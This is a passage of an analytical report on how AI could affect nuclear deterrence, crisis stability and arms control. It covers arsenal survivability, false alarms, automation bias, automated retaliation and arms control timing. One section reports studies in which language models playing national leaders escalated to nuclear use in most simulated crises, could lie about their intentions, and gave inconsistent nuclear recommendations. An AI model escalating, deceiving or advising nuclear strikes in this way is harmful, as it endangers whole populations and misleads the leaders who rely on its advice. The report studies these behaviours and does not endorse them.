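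Assuming that damage is proportional to the number of surviving weapons understates the harm to the attacker, because a victim with five weapons left would probably aim them at the largest cities. Still, a few surviving weapons deter a government tempted by gain much better than one that expects to be attacked anyway. Winter-Levy regards how much damage a country would accept as a political question that depends on the stakes and the leader and is hard to settle in advance.

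Small arsenals raise a different difficulty, because an attack might destroy every weapon. The next table is based on the assumptions that an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each weapon, independently of the others, and that any weapon that gets through causes the full damage.

| Weapons in the arsenal | Chance that none survives | Gain needed | Chance that none gets through if defences stop 90% of survivors | Gain needed |
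|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 655 | 95% | 52 |
| 200 | 13% | 6,470 | 82% | 223 |
| 600 | 0.2% | 415,000 | 55% | 824 |

*D = 1000 and I = 1, with waiting assumed safe.*

A state with 600 weapons can be nearly sure of retaliating against an attacker that has no missile defences, while a state with 50 will probably lose them all. Winter-Levy and Lalwani's case is therefore strongest for the major powers and considerably weaker for a state like North Korea. Britain's position depends more on how many of its submarines are at sea than on how many warheads it has.

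However, a small arsenal can grow. In the table, expanding an arsenal from 50 weapons to 200 multiplies the gain an attacker needs by about ten if the attacker has no defences and by about four if it does. France announced in March 2026 that it would enlarge its arsenal, but Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) attributes the decision to European security and doesn't mention AI as a motive.

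### Adapting at the speed of AI

The argument about countermeasures assumes that the defender has time to adopt them. Winter-Levy concedes that if AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt, there will be windows of vulnerability, when a strike is more likely to succeed than before or after. A sudden advance in AI or a slow bureaucracy in a threatened state could create such a window.

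The Cold War offers mixed evidence about how quickly states adapt. Long (2026), in *History, Strategy, and Technology*, describes the Soviet nuclear force of 1962 as small and badly protected. By the end of that decade, it was roughly as large as the American force and had become much harder to destroy. American dominance under the sea began to erode only at the very end of the Cold War. Winter-Levy cites earlier research by Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, who found that the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines well between the 1960s and the 1980s. The submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow passages to reach the open ocean.

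In Winter-Levy's account, this advantage never came close to making a disarming strike possible. But it lasted about 20 years, so Soviet adaptation at sea can't have kept the peace during that time. The Soviet missiles on land presumably mattered more. This history is a better argument for having several kinds of weapon than for trusting states to adapt quickly.

Major weapons still take a long time to replace. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, note that the United States formally began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and plans to finish it in 2031. Even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a scenario in which, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. By 2040, the field would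 have made a century's progress, putting it about 50 years beyond what planners had expected the submarines to face by the time they retired. The last of the twelve submarines would not yet have gone on its first patrol.

Even with a century's worth of scientific progress, the attacker would still have to build a network of sensors and place it in the sea. Like Pimpale, Winter-Levy expects rivals to notice construction on this scale and respond. He thinks advances in software could create a more dangerous period. If the United States used better AI to analyse the satellite images and intercepted signals it already collects, its rivals might not learn that it could now find their launchers, and they would have no particular reason to start hiding them better.

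The attacker would need time as well. Its armed forces would have to test the system, rewrite their plans and convince a leader to act, and Winter-Levy expects all of this to lag well behind the technology. A temporary advantage is useful only if it lasts longer than these preparations. Lalwani still said that a fast jump in the technology could "really change the calculus", and both want governments to watch for one even if they think it improbable.

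A state can also prepare for a breakthrough it might not detect. Generous and colleagues doubt that modifying today's weapons would be enough and think it safer to have many different ways of retaliating, including some the United States developed but never deployed.

### An arms race even if deterrence holds

Rivals may respond to this approach in kind, and Generous and colleagues acknowledge that it could set off a destabilising arms race. Fearon and Winter-Levy have the same worry about countermeasures in general.

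Several of the cheap measures also make accidents more likely. Launchers that drive faster crash more often. Crews that use their radios less are harder to control, and letting them decide when to fire, in case an attacker cuts communications, increases the risk of an unauthorised launch. Winter-Levy and Lalwani are especially concerned about states with fewer resources and less experience managing nuclear weapons, such as India and Pakistan.

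Relying on countermeasures could also make states less willing to accept limits, because a government that expects to need more warheads or launchers has a reason to refuse a treaty that caps them. Winter-Levy and Lalwani still want American officials to act before the effects of AI are clear. They recommend checking nuclear systems for weaknesses that AI could exploit and using arms control talks to strengthen the political and legal barriers to a first strike.

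## The view that fear, speed and error matter more than real capability

Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect retaliation to remain possible but worry that the measures protecting it could cause accidents. Many other analysts consider accidents and misjudgements the main danger. They argue that new technology could make nuclear war more likely even if no country gains the ability to disarm another, because leaders act on what they believe, often in a hurry and sometimes on bad information.

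In February 2025, the security researcher Herbert Lin used a chatbot to search for recent publications on AI and nuclear weapons. He reported in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that the prevailing opinion in several hundred results was negative because of fears about strategic stability and escalation, especially by accident. His search left out articles by the US military or about its opinions, so it is only a rough guide to published opinion.

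Under the threshold formula, fear alone rarely justifies a disarming strike that will probably fail. But fear could still lead to war if a leader who believes in damage limitation struck first because an attack seemed to be coming, or if a government retaliated for an attack that hadn't happened. A government that retaliated by mistake might have no expectation of disarming its rival, because it would believe the war had already begun.

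### Fear of losing the deterrent

If AI-linked sensors weaken a government's confidence in its submarines and mobile launchers, it may feel pressure to use them early in a crisis, before it loses them. This is one of several dangers that the political scientist Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, examines in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). The pressure could arise even if the sensors don't work, as long as the government suspects that they might, and a denial from their owner would do little to ease that suspicion.

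A frightened government might change its nuclear posture long before any crisis. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025) warns that fear of falling behind in AI could push a state to automate more of its nuclear forces, add new kinds of weapon or adopt launch on warning. Horowitz expects the temptation to be greatest where confidence is already low, as in North Korea and perhaps Pakistan. He also thinks low confidence may explain Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons such as Poseidon, an underwater drone. Russia considers itself weaker than the United States in conventional forces, so it may expect to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war.

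Fear can also grow as each side reacts to the other. Suppose news of a sensor leads one government to raise its estimate of the chance of attack by 4 percentage points, and each government then raises its own estimate by half of the other's latest increase. The first government's estimate stops rising after about 5 points. If each reacts by nine-tenths of the other's increase, it rises 21 points. If each reacts in full, nothing stops the rise. Whether the same sensor causes brief alarm or a serious crisis could therefore depend on how well the rivals communicate.

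### Less time to decide

AI could speed up the conventional fighting that might come before a nuclear decision, though it doesn't make ballistic missiles fly faster. Horowitz argues that if armies fight at "machine speed", a government may fear losing a war, or losing its leaders, before it has had time to think about nuclear weapons. It could respond by adopting launch on warning or by giving commanders advance permission to fire. Under pressure, people also rely more on quick intuition and less on deliberate reasoning. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* adds that hurried commanders might choose from an algorithm's list of options and miss a more creative solution.

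Haste is dangerous mainly because warnings can be false. The table shows how likely an alarm is to be real if a warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks. That probability depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm.

| Situation | Chance of an attack that day | Chance of a false alarm that day | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
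| Crisis | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 91% |
| Calm, better system | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| Crisis, better system | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 99% |

*Illustrative figures.*

In calm times, an officer who dismisses an alarm from the first system will usually be right. In a crisis, the same alarm should be taken seriously if the chance of an attack really has risen to 1 in 100. Fear and technical error make each other worse when leaders only imagine that it has, because they will then be 91 per cent sure that an alarm is real when the chance is 9 per cent.

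On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's Oko early-warning system showed incoming American missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, reported a malfunction to his superiors instead of an attack, and he was right. Horowitz thinks that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the system. That is hard to know because Soviet leaders would still have had to order a launch, but they would have had only minutes to find the error themselves.

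The Soviet Union also had a computer program, VRYAN, to assess the risk of an American first strike. Drawing on a 1990 report by a US intelligence advisory board, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) write in *Out of the Loop* that Soviet officials biased the program's output by giving it selective data that tended to confirm their belief in American aggressiveness. This contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces in response to Able Archer, a NATO nuclear exercise. VRYAN inflated the estimate in the table's second column, and a government that starts from an inflated estimate finds a false alarm harder to dismiss.

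Neither system used machine learning, but a modern system that did could easily repeat VRYAN's mistake. Nobody has records of real nuclear attacks from which an AI system could learn, so its designers would have to use simulated attacks, which reflect what the simulation's makers expect an enemy to do.

### Precautions that look like an attack

A state that fears a first strike can send its mobile launchers out of their garrisons and its submarines to sea. A state planning a first strike would do much the same to protect its remaining weapons from retaliation. High readiness is just as ambiguous, since missiles that can launch within minutes can be used either to retaliate or to attack first. AI could help a rival notice such movements sooner, but satellite images don't show why a launcher has left its base.

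Able Archer is the closest historical example, although the ambiguous activity in that case was an exercise. Otherwise, this part of the argument rests mostly on reasoning, which supports different conclusions. Once a state has hidden its launchers, it has less need to fire them quickly, so dispersal may calm its own leaders while it alarms their rivals. Timing probably matters most. Regular peacetime patrols protect a force without signalling anything new, but a sudden departure during a crisis could look like the first step of an attack.

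### Too much trust in machines

People often trust automated advice more than they should, a tendency that psychologists call automation bias. Horowitz cites research by Linda Skitka and two colleagues in which people did a monitoring task with or without a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid did worse. They missed events that it failed to point out, and they followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other indicators that were always correct. In 2003, operators of the American Patriot air-defence system also put too much confidence in its ability to tell friend from foe, which led to deaths by friendly fire.

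Automation bias could reduce the benefit of better warning systems. In the table, when false alarms become ten times rarer, the chance that a peacetime alarm is real rises from 9 to 50 per cent. The better system would produce a false alarm about once in 27 years, so many officers would finish their careers without seeing one. They would find it hard to treat an alarm as equally likely to be false or real.

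Horowitz expects trust in a technology to pass through three stages. At first people trust it too much. After some failures they trust it too little, even as it improves. With experience, their trust comes to match its performance. He thinks nuclear risk is highest in the first stage, when a military might rely on an immature warning system or take chances in a crisis because it overrates its own surveillance. He and Lauren Kahn have found that people with a little knowledge of AI are especially prone to overconfidence, and he recommends training for everyone from warning officers to senior policymakers.

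A machine can influence the use of nuclear weapons without having authority over them. The American general Jack Shanahan made this point at an Arms Control Association event in September 2026. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, he says the most serious risks may come from AI speeding up decisions and "shaping what commanders believe to be true". Much of the information that reaches nuclear commanders comes from conventional intelligence and planning systems, so a rule that only a human may order a launch doesn't protect that person from being misled.

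### Automated retaliation

A government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike may automate part of its retaliation, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz examine a more aggressive use of automation, which is to make threats to start a nuclear war more believable. Such threats are hard to believe when the target also has nuclear weapons, because carrying them out would probably be suicidal. A computer would not hold back for that reason unless it was programmed to. The strategist Thomas Schelling compared nuclear crises to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Handing the launch decision to a computer resembles throwing the steering wheel out of the car, because the government gives up its ability to back down.

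Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain. Respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin first vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces, then threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if it did. In one version of the nuclear threat, humans would control the decision to launch, and in the other, an AI system would launch automatically. Members of the public read one version, while Members of Parliament (MPs) read both in random order. The table compares the automated threat with the human-controlled one.

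| What respondents judged | 800 members of the public, September 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (about 39% for both) |
| Whether to defy the threat | Less support | No significant difference | 9 points less support |
| Chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

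The second survey and the survey of MPs used milder wording, which didn't say that a computer would make the final decision. The MPs' answers are the most relevant to government behaviour. MPs didn't think an automated threat was more likely to be carried out, yet they were less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was in charge, or that they thought voters would more easily forgive them for backing down. The effect was also small, at 0.18 points on the seven-point scale of support.

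Making the threat explicit mattered more than automating it. In the first survey, 35 per cent of respondents thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon after the vague warning, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit threat. Explicit threats also had a drawback for the country making them, because they increased public support for military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament. Automation didn't significantly add to that drawback. This suggests that nuclear threats of any kind could make the threatened population less willing to accept arms limits.

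These surveys measure how people in a threatened country react when intelligence agencies confirm that the threat is real. A real government would have to convince its rival that the system existed and was switched on, and it would be unlikely to share the computer code as proof. It might prefer to bluff, because a bluff carries no risk of a malfunction. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest" and say that most leaders are unlikely to automate nuclear use. The surveys show that automation could bring a benefit, but not that any government would accept the risks to obtain it.

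### Language models in simulated crises

Other researchers have tested AI models by having them play national leaders or recommend decisions. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set the language models GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) and Gemini 3 Flash (Google) against one another in 21 simulated crises. All three companies have since released newer generations, and Claude Sonnet 4 already had a successor when Payne published in February.

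The models led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced their intentions, and they could lie. At nuclear levels, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that an accident would make a move more aggressive than the model intended, and only the side that suffered the accident knew.

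At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, meant for battlefield targets, in 95 per cent of the games. The press reported this figure widely. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (Singer, 2026) says the models reached for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time", but the figure is a share of games, and the games contained more than 650 decisions. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it in one, and in the other two an accident turned a lesser nuclear move by GPT-5.2 into a full attack.

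Time pressure seemed to change GPT-5.2's behavior greatly. It was cautious in games without a deadline and lost all four that it played against other models, but it won six of the eight games with a deadline and used nuclear weapons in every one. This fits the argument that haste is dangerous, but the deadlines came with different scenarios, some of which also described a threat to the country's survival. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

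The rules also rewarded escalation, though they did not make it inevitable. The side that made the more aggressive move gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Threats against the enemy's homeland earned little until somebody had used a nuclear weapon, which gave the models a reason to use one. One scenario included the claim that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate", which strategists dispute. In one game with this scenario, Claude still chose to de-escalate, reasoning that both sides "may be misreading defensive preparations as offensive first-strike positioning".

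*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler test. A team from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios and varied which country the model was advising. Eight models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B. By December 2026, newer generations had replaced at least the Claude, Gemini, GPT and Qwen models.

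In the 76 crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, and threats and use together made up between 8 per cent (ERNIE) and 23 per cent (GLM) of answers. This combined share averaged 31 per cent when the models advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in national strategy.

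The two studies conflict less than the figures of 95 and 2 per cent suggest. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides made about 31 decisions per game between them. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of leading to nuclear use, just under half of the games would include it at least once. Payne's rules, and the way each aggressive move provoked another, presumably account for much of the remaining difference.

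The benchmark's most worrying finding for anyone who wants AI advice in a crisis is probably that models answer inconsistently. When the researchers asked a model the same question five times, it gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. For 24 per cent of them, it recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some answers but not in others. A leader who asked only once could not tell how likely the model was to answer differently.

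The benchmark also included 25 scenarios about agreements to limit nuclear weapons or their spread. GLM and Gemini declined to cooperate in about 70 per cent of their answers, while ERNIE and GPT-5.2 cooperated in more than half. But the models could only accept or refuse. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a small sample of questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms control answers and each time proposed conditional cooperation. The refusals may therefore reflect the available choices more than the models' attitude to arms control.

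Neither study shows how a government would behave, but both are better evidence about the advice that leaders might receive. Nobody who ordered a strike in these tests would die from the retaliation, and neither study compares the models with people facing the same choices. Human players can be aggressive too. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games with military officers, officials and academics in which some groups could hack the enemy's nuclear command network. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of those groups launched a nuclear attack, although no government has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. The AI studies suggest that a model's recommendations could depend on the deadline, the wording and chance, so good behaviour in one test is weak evidence of good behaviour in a real crisis.

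### Better warning and cautious militaries

Horowitz points out that AI could also give leaders more time to deliberate by recognising a launch sooner, and that a more accurate system would produce fewer false alarms. With the figures in the table above, the more accurate system would give a false alarm about once in 27 years, compared with once in less than three years for the less accurate one. Automation bias would cancel that gain only if it made officers about ten times as likely to act on any given false alarm.

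Militaries also have strong reasons to be careful, because they want their weapons to work and dislike giving up control. They test new systems thoroughly. Most leaders prefer to keep their options open in a crisis, which makes automatic retaliation unattractive to them. Horowitz considers it unlikely that even a government afraid of losing its leaders would fully automate its early warning, because militaries increasingly understand how such systems fail. Singer argues that using nuclear weapons will remain a political decision. These arguments are a better response to the fear that a machine will start a war by itself than to Shanahan's concern, because leaders can still base a political decision on a machine's mistake.

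Caution also has risks, because in Horowitz's second stage, when trust has fallen too low, a military might ignore a system that could have exposed a false alarm. He compares this with the American Civil War, when Union generals kept familiar muzzle-loading rifles although better ones were available. But he thinks a little excess doubt may be useful in detecting missile attacks, because it offsets automation bias.

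There is some evidence that nuclear states are being cautious about AI. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) that AI could have "world-ending effects" if militaries misused it in nuclear operations, but could also reduce risk by improving early warning and making retaliation more secure. In their follow-up for War on the Rocks, *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), they report that putting AI into nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although some work continues, such as protecting the command network from cyberattack. They also see modest progress towards agreement among nuclear states on keeping humans in control.

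The Pentagon has instead focused on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work. Scharre and Depp note that American forces used AI for intelligence and planning in recent operations in Iran. This focus is only partly reassuring, because Shanahan expects these systems to shape what nuclear commanders believe. A military can keep AI out of its nuclear forces and still depend on it for the information behind a nuclear decision.

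Horowitz concludes that the outcome will depend mainly on how confident states are that they can retaliate. The more secure they feel, the less reason they have to take risks with AI. If he is right, fear and real capability are closely connected, and submarines that a rival can't find reduce both fear and actual vulnerability. But a government can misjudge its own forces. It may feel safe when its submarines are vulnerable, or panic over a sensor that doesn't work when they are secure.

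This view also gives governments a reason to accept some limits early. Rivals that disagree about who will lead in AI can still both want to avoid an accidental war. Horowitz suggests an agreement to share information about incidents involving autonomous military systems, modelled on the Cold War agreement about incidents at sea. Neither side would need to know how powerful the technology will become. SIPRI is less hopeful about limits on the technology itself, because states may keep adding AI to their nuclear forces in the hope of a strategic advantage, even while they discuss the dangers.

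## The claim that states will not accept limits until the technologies mature

SIPRI's doubts about limiting AI are based on governments' hopes of a strategic advantage. Those hopes also support the broader claim that nuclear-armed states will not accept limits on their nuclear arms until AI, autonomous systems and quantum computing have matured, so that governments know what they are bargaining over. This claim could be true even if no technology ever makes a disarming strike possible.

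### Who makes the claim

Heather Williams of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, comes close to this claim in *The nuclear order and emerging technologies* (2024), where she writes that competing states may resist limiting new technologies "until they reach maturity" and their military uses are clearer. But she is writing about limits on the technologies, and a government could refuse every restriction on military AI and still sign a treaty that caps its warheads.

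Nadezhda Arbatova of the Russian Academy of Sciences links technology to nuclear treaties more directly. In her essay for *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* (Arbatova, Perkovich and van Hooft, 2024), she attributes the declining interest in arms control to new technologies and the lack of methods for controlling them. Neither she nor Williams recommends waiting for the technologies to mature. The claim that states will not accept limits until then combines three arguments, about future advantage, survivability and inspection, which several writers make for different purposes.

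### Giving up a possible lead

A government that expects to gain from a technology has little reason to accept limits on it. Anna Péczeli of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, thinks an American proposal for limits is very unlikely to succeed while Russia and China believe they can outcompete the United States (*Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*, 2024). Williams quotes the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, who in 2021 called technological innovation "the main battlefield of the international strategic game".

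The pursuit of advantage can also lead to a treaty. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) identifies disarmament, stability and advantage as the three purposes of arms control, and argues that governments have usually pursued several at once. A state may want a limit to preserve its lead or, if it is behind, to hold back its rival. George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment, in his essay alongside Arbatova's, quotes President Nixon telling an adviser in 1972 that unless you know what the other side wants, "you don't know how to screw 'em". Nixon signed two arms agreements with Moscow that year. Hope of advantage therefore prevents agreement only when a state expects to gain more by competing than by freezing the current balance.

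### Keeping spare weapons

Williams expects any state that relies on nuclear weapons to insist on a force that would survive an attack. If new technology puts that survival in doubt, the state may improve or enlarge its arsenal.

Suppose a government wants 50 weapons to survive a first strike. It needs 100 if half would survive, but 500 if only a tenth would. A cautious government that can't tell which is true will keep 500 and reject any lower cap. Waiting for the technologies to mature could show that 100 are enough, but it could also confirm that the government needs all 500. The government could safely agree to a limit of 500 today, so its doubt is a better argument for a high cap than for no cap.

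Cold War history gives the argument some support. Brad Roberts, a former Pentagon official, recounts it in a chapter of *Aligning Arms Control with the New Security Environment* (Albertson, 2024), drawing on Thomas Schelling. American strategists first realised that their own retaliatory force might not survive an attack, and then that Soviet leaders had the same fear. When Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told the Senate that he was pleased the Soviet Union was protecting its missiles, some senators asked why he didn't want them to be vulnerable. He answered that Moscow would consider attacking first only if it thought its own forces were vulnerable. The two countries limited missile defences in 1972, after both had begun building forces that could survive an attack.

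But a government that fears a technology may demand limits on it before it matures. According to Péczeli, President Putin has repeatedly made legally binding limits on missile defence a condition for further talks on nuclear reductions. American interceptors are still improving, but Russia's fear of them already leads it to seek limits on missile defence and resist further limits on nuclear weapons.

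### Limits that are hard to define or inspect

Nuclear treaties have mostly limited things that inspectors and satellites can count, such as missiles and bombers. Péczeli points out that neither inspections nor satellites work for many of the new technologies. Many also have civilian uses, so governments are unlikely to ban them outright. Marion Messmer of Chatham House, a London research institute, adds in *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race* (2026) that states probably won't let rivals examine their military software.

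States broadly agree that humans should keep control of nuclear decisions, but this principle can be hard to turn into a rule. SIPRI notes that states have yet to define which actions a human must oversee.

Negotiators would also have to guess which technologies will matter. *Mapping the Influence* (2024), by BASIC, a British organisation that works on nuclear disarmament, ranks technologies by their influence on the conditions for a future agreement. The highest category includes autonomous operations on computer networks, but also room-temperature superconductors, which nobody had convincingly made at ordinary pressure. Lethal autonomous weapons are one category lower, and AI that supports military decisions is lower still.

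Waiting for the technologies to mature would solve only part of this problem. Once a system exists, negotiators can describe it and decide what to restrict, but finished software is as easy to copy and hide as unfinished software. If inspection is the real obstacle, it will remain after the technologies mature.

### Weapons that states no longer need

In *Disarmament by Replacement* (October 2026), Williams gives a historical reason to expect nuclear disarmament, at least, to come late. She argues that states have repeatedly given up weapons they no longer needed and almost never those they still valued. Once a new weapon does an old one's job better, governments become willing to abolish the old one. Her examples include crossbows, cavalry and dreadnoughts, the big-gun battleships of the early twentieth century.

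She examines two cases closely, zeppelins and offensive biological weapons. According to the abstract of *Disarmament by Replacement*, an earlier Belfer Center seminar on military balloons and biological weapons, she found that disarmament happens when something "better" can do a similar job. She offers this as an alternative to two common explanations, that moral and legal pressure makes a weapon unacceptable or that disarmament follows an easing of international tension.

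Airships fit her pattern fairly well. Germany bombed Britain with zeppelins from 1915, but British pilots learned to shoot them down, and aeroplanes replaced them as bombers. Earlier, at the Hague peace conference of 1899, when military aviation barely existed, governments had agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. When a second conference renewed the ban in 1907, Germany, France and Russia did not sign. The 1899 agreement counts against the claim that states never accept limits before a technology matures, but the missing signatures in 1907 suggest that states may abandon such limits once the technology looks useful.

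Biological weapons are a more mixed case. The United States renounced them in 1969, when it already had thousands of nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Soviet Union also had a large nuclear arsenal and joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, but it secretly kept a large programme to develop them. Having nuclear weapons as a replacement was evidently not enough to make it give up biological ones.

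Williams's rule is also hard to test, because once a government has given up a weapon, it is easy to conclude that the government no longer needed it. The rule is also about abolition, whereas most nuclear treaties set caps. The United States and Russia valued their long-range nuclear weapons throughout the half-century in which they accepted limits on them.

Whatever replaces nuclear weapons might be worse. Williams suggests three candidates: advanced conventional weapons, synthetic biological agents and something that a "helpful" AI agent invents. Together, these could take over some roles of nuclear weapons, including deterring attack, conferring prestige and destroying deeply buried targets. She warns that they could be easier to use, less humane and increasingly outside human control. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Disarmament Activists Need to Keep an Eye on What Defense Would Replace* quotes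 a similar argument from the futurist Jamais Cascio. In his scenario for the 2030s, China puts tungsten rods the size of telephone poles on 46 orbiting platforms as an alternative to nuclear weapons.

Williams's historical account suggests that states will wait, but she thinks waiting would be dangerous and wants governments to start managing possible successors now. She proposes that the five nuclear powers recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) discuss them in their existing talks, and that the US government work with the companies developing them.

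### The case for agreeing early

Before a technology matures, no government can be sure it will lead, so a limit can insure all of them against falling behind. Few people have a stake in blocking a limit at that stage. Once a weapon is in service, factories, military careers and regional jobs depend on it, and those who benefit will lobby to keep it.

Messmer also argues that governments find it easier to talk about subjects on which their positions haven't hardened. Chinese officials have often turned down American requests for nuclear talks by pointing to China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. Governments are still working out what they want on space systems and AI in nuclear decisions. Messmer thinks talks on these subjects could be easier to start than talks on nuclear arsenals and could prepare the ground for a later treaty. The Arms Control Association has also called for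 high-level American and Chinese talks on AI in nuclear weapons systems, without waiting for relations to improve.

Messmer's own evidence is mixed. Ten of the more than 30 arms control experts she contacted in Europe and North America answered her survey, and most of the ten thought a crisis was the most likely route to new limits between the United States and Russia. Messmer thinks a destabilising breakthrough in weapons or missile defence could have a similar effect. States would then return to negotiations because they had seen what a technology could do, which fits the claim better than it fits her argument for starting early. She also notes that Russia has shown little interest in discussing new technologies with the other four recognised nuclear powers.

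Her broad definition of arms control includes expert dialogues, advance notice of missile tests and codes of conduct, and her case for acting early is most convincing for measures like these. A government may be willing to discuss AI while its position is still forming but refuse to cap its missiles.

### When waiting helps and when it hurts

A simple example shows how the timing of an agreement could matter. Suppose that a technology may give one of two states a decisive edge, worth 100 to its owner and costing the rival 100. A limit would stop either state from getting the edge and would save each of them 10 in military spending. Without a limit, a state's expected gain is

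100 × (its own chance of getting the edge − its rival's chance)

If a state thinks its chance equals its rival's, it expects to gain nothing from competing, so a limit that saves 10 is attractive. If it rates its own chance at 50 per cent and its rival's at 10 per cent, it expects to gain 40 from competing and refuses the limit. It might still agree if the rival offered a large enough concession on something else, such as another type of weapon. The table compares five situations for states A and B.

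| Situation | A expects from competing | B expects from competing | Do both accept the limit? | Concession from B that would make both accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before maturity, both think the chances are equal | 0 | 0 | Yes | None needed |
| Before maturity, both think A is favoured (50% to 10%) | 40 | −40 | No | Worth 30 to 50 |
| Before maturity, each thinks it is favoured itself (50% to 10%) | 40 | 40 | No | None possible |
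| After maturity, A has the edge | 100 | −100 | No | Worth 90 to 110 |
| After maturity, nobody has the edge | 0 | 0 | Yes | None needed |

*Illustrative figures. The limit saves each state 10.*

Waiting prevents agreement if the states start out thinking their chances are equal and one of them then pulls ahead. The leader refuses more firmly than a state that only hopes to lead, because it would be giving up a certain 100 rather than an expected 40. In theory, the state that is behind could still persuade the leader to accept a limit, but it would have to concede almost as much as it stood to lose.

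If both states are overconfident about a technology, waiting can help them agree to limits. Each expects to gain 40, but one side's gain is the other's loss, so they can't both be right. No concession can satisfy both while they disagree this much. If the technology turns out to give neither an edge, they no longer have this reason to refuse limits.

States that already think their chances are equal gain nothing by waiting. Suppose each of two states has a 30 per cent chance of getting the edge, with a 40 per cent chance that neither does, and signing now is worth 10 to each. If they wait, they will sign only if neither gets the edge. Waiting is therefore worth 4 to each on average, because the expected gain from winning the edge and the expected loss from the other state winning it cancel out.

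The example gives winning and losing equal weight, but a government might care much more about losing its deterrent than about threatening its rival's. If it values the loss at 500 and the gain at 100, even the state that sees a 50 per cent chance of winning and a 10 per cent chance of losing expects no net gain from competing, and it would sign a limit that saved it money. Early agreement is therefore more plausible for technologies that threaten survivability than for those that offer only a modest military benefit.

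Péczeli's account suggests that each great power may be confident about a different contest. Russia and China have shown that they can enlarge their nuclear forces quickly, while the United States is struggling to maintain its own but has an advantage in the advanced computer chips that AI needs. If each government thinks its own strength will decide the outcome, the situation resembles the third row of the table, and a limit will have to wait until at least one of them changes its mind. But their different strengths also give them something to trade. BASIC expects future agreements to be asymmetric and to cover several kinds of weapon, which would let a state accept limits on the weapons where it leads in exchange for limits on those where its rivals do.

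### Limits that don't depend on the technology

Some limits could work without anyone knowing how the technologies will develop. Péczeli would let states keep developing them and restrict only the most destabilising uses. She proposes, among other measures, that states promise not to launch cyber operations against another state's nuclear forces or command network. She admits this would be hard to verify and suggests enforcing it by threatening to respond in kind. That threat might discourage peacetime intrusions, but it would hardly stop a state about to attempt a disarming strike.

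Her other proposals are easier to check. States could keep their satellites at least 700 kilometres from the high-altitude satellites that warn of a missile attack, a distance proposed by researchers at the Carnegie Endowment. If a satellite came closer, its target would have some time to react. The United States and Russia could also exchange ten-year plans for deploying missile interceptors and promise perhaps three years' notice of any change. Pimpale estimates that a large field of interceptors would take three to five years to build. The notice might therefore come up to two years after construction began, but the rival would still have three years to respond before the interceptors were in place.

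Péczeli generally favours political pledges for fast-changing technologies because governments can agree on them quickly and revise them as they learn more, though governments can also abandon such pledges quickly. She is more hopeful about treaties for things that states can count, such as hypersonic gliders, which manoeuvre on their way to a target.

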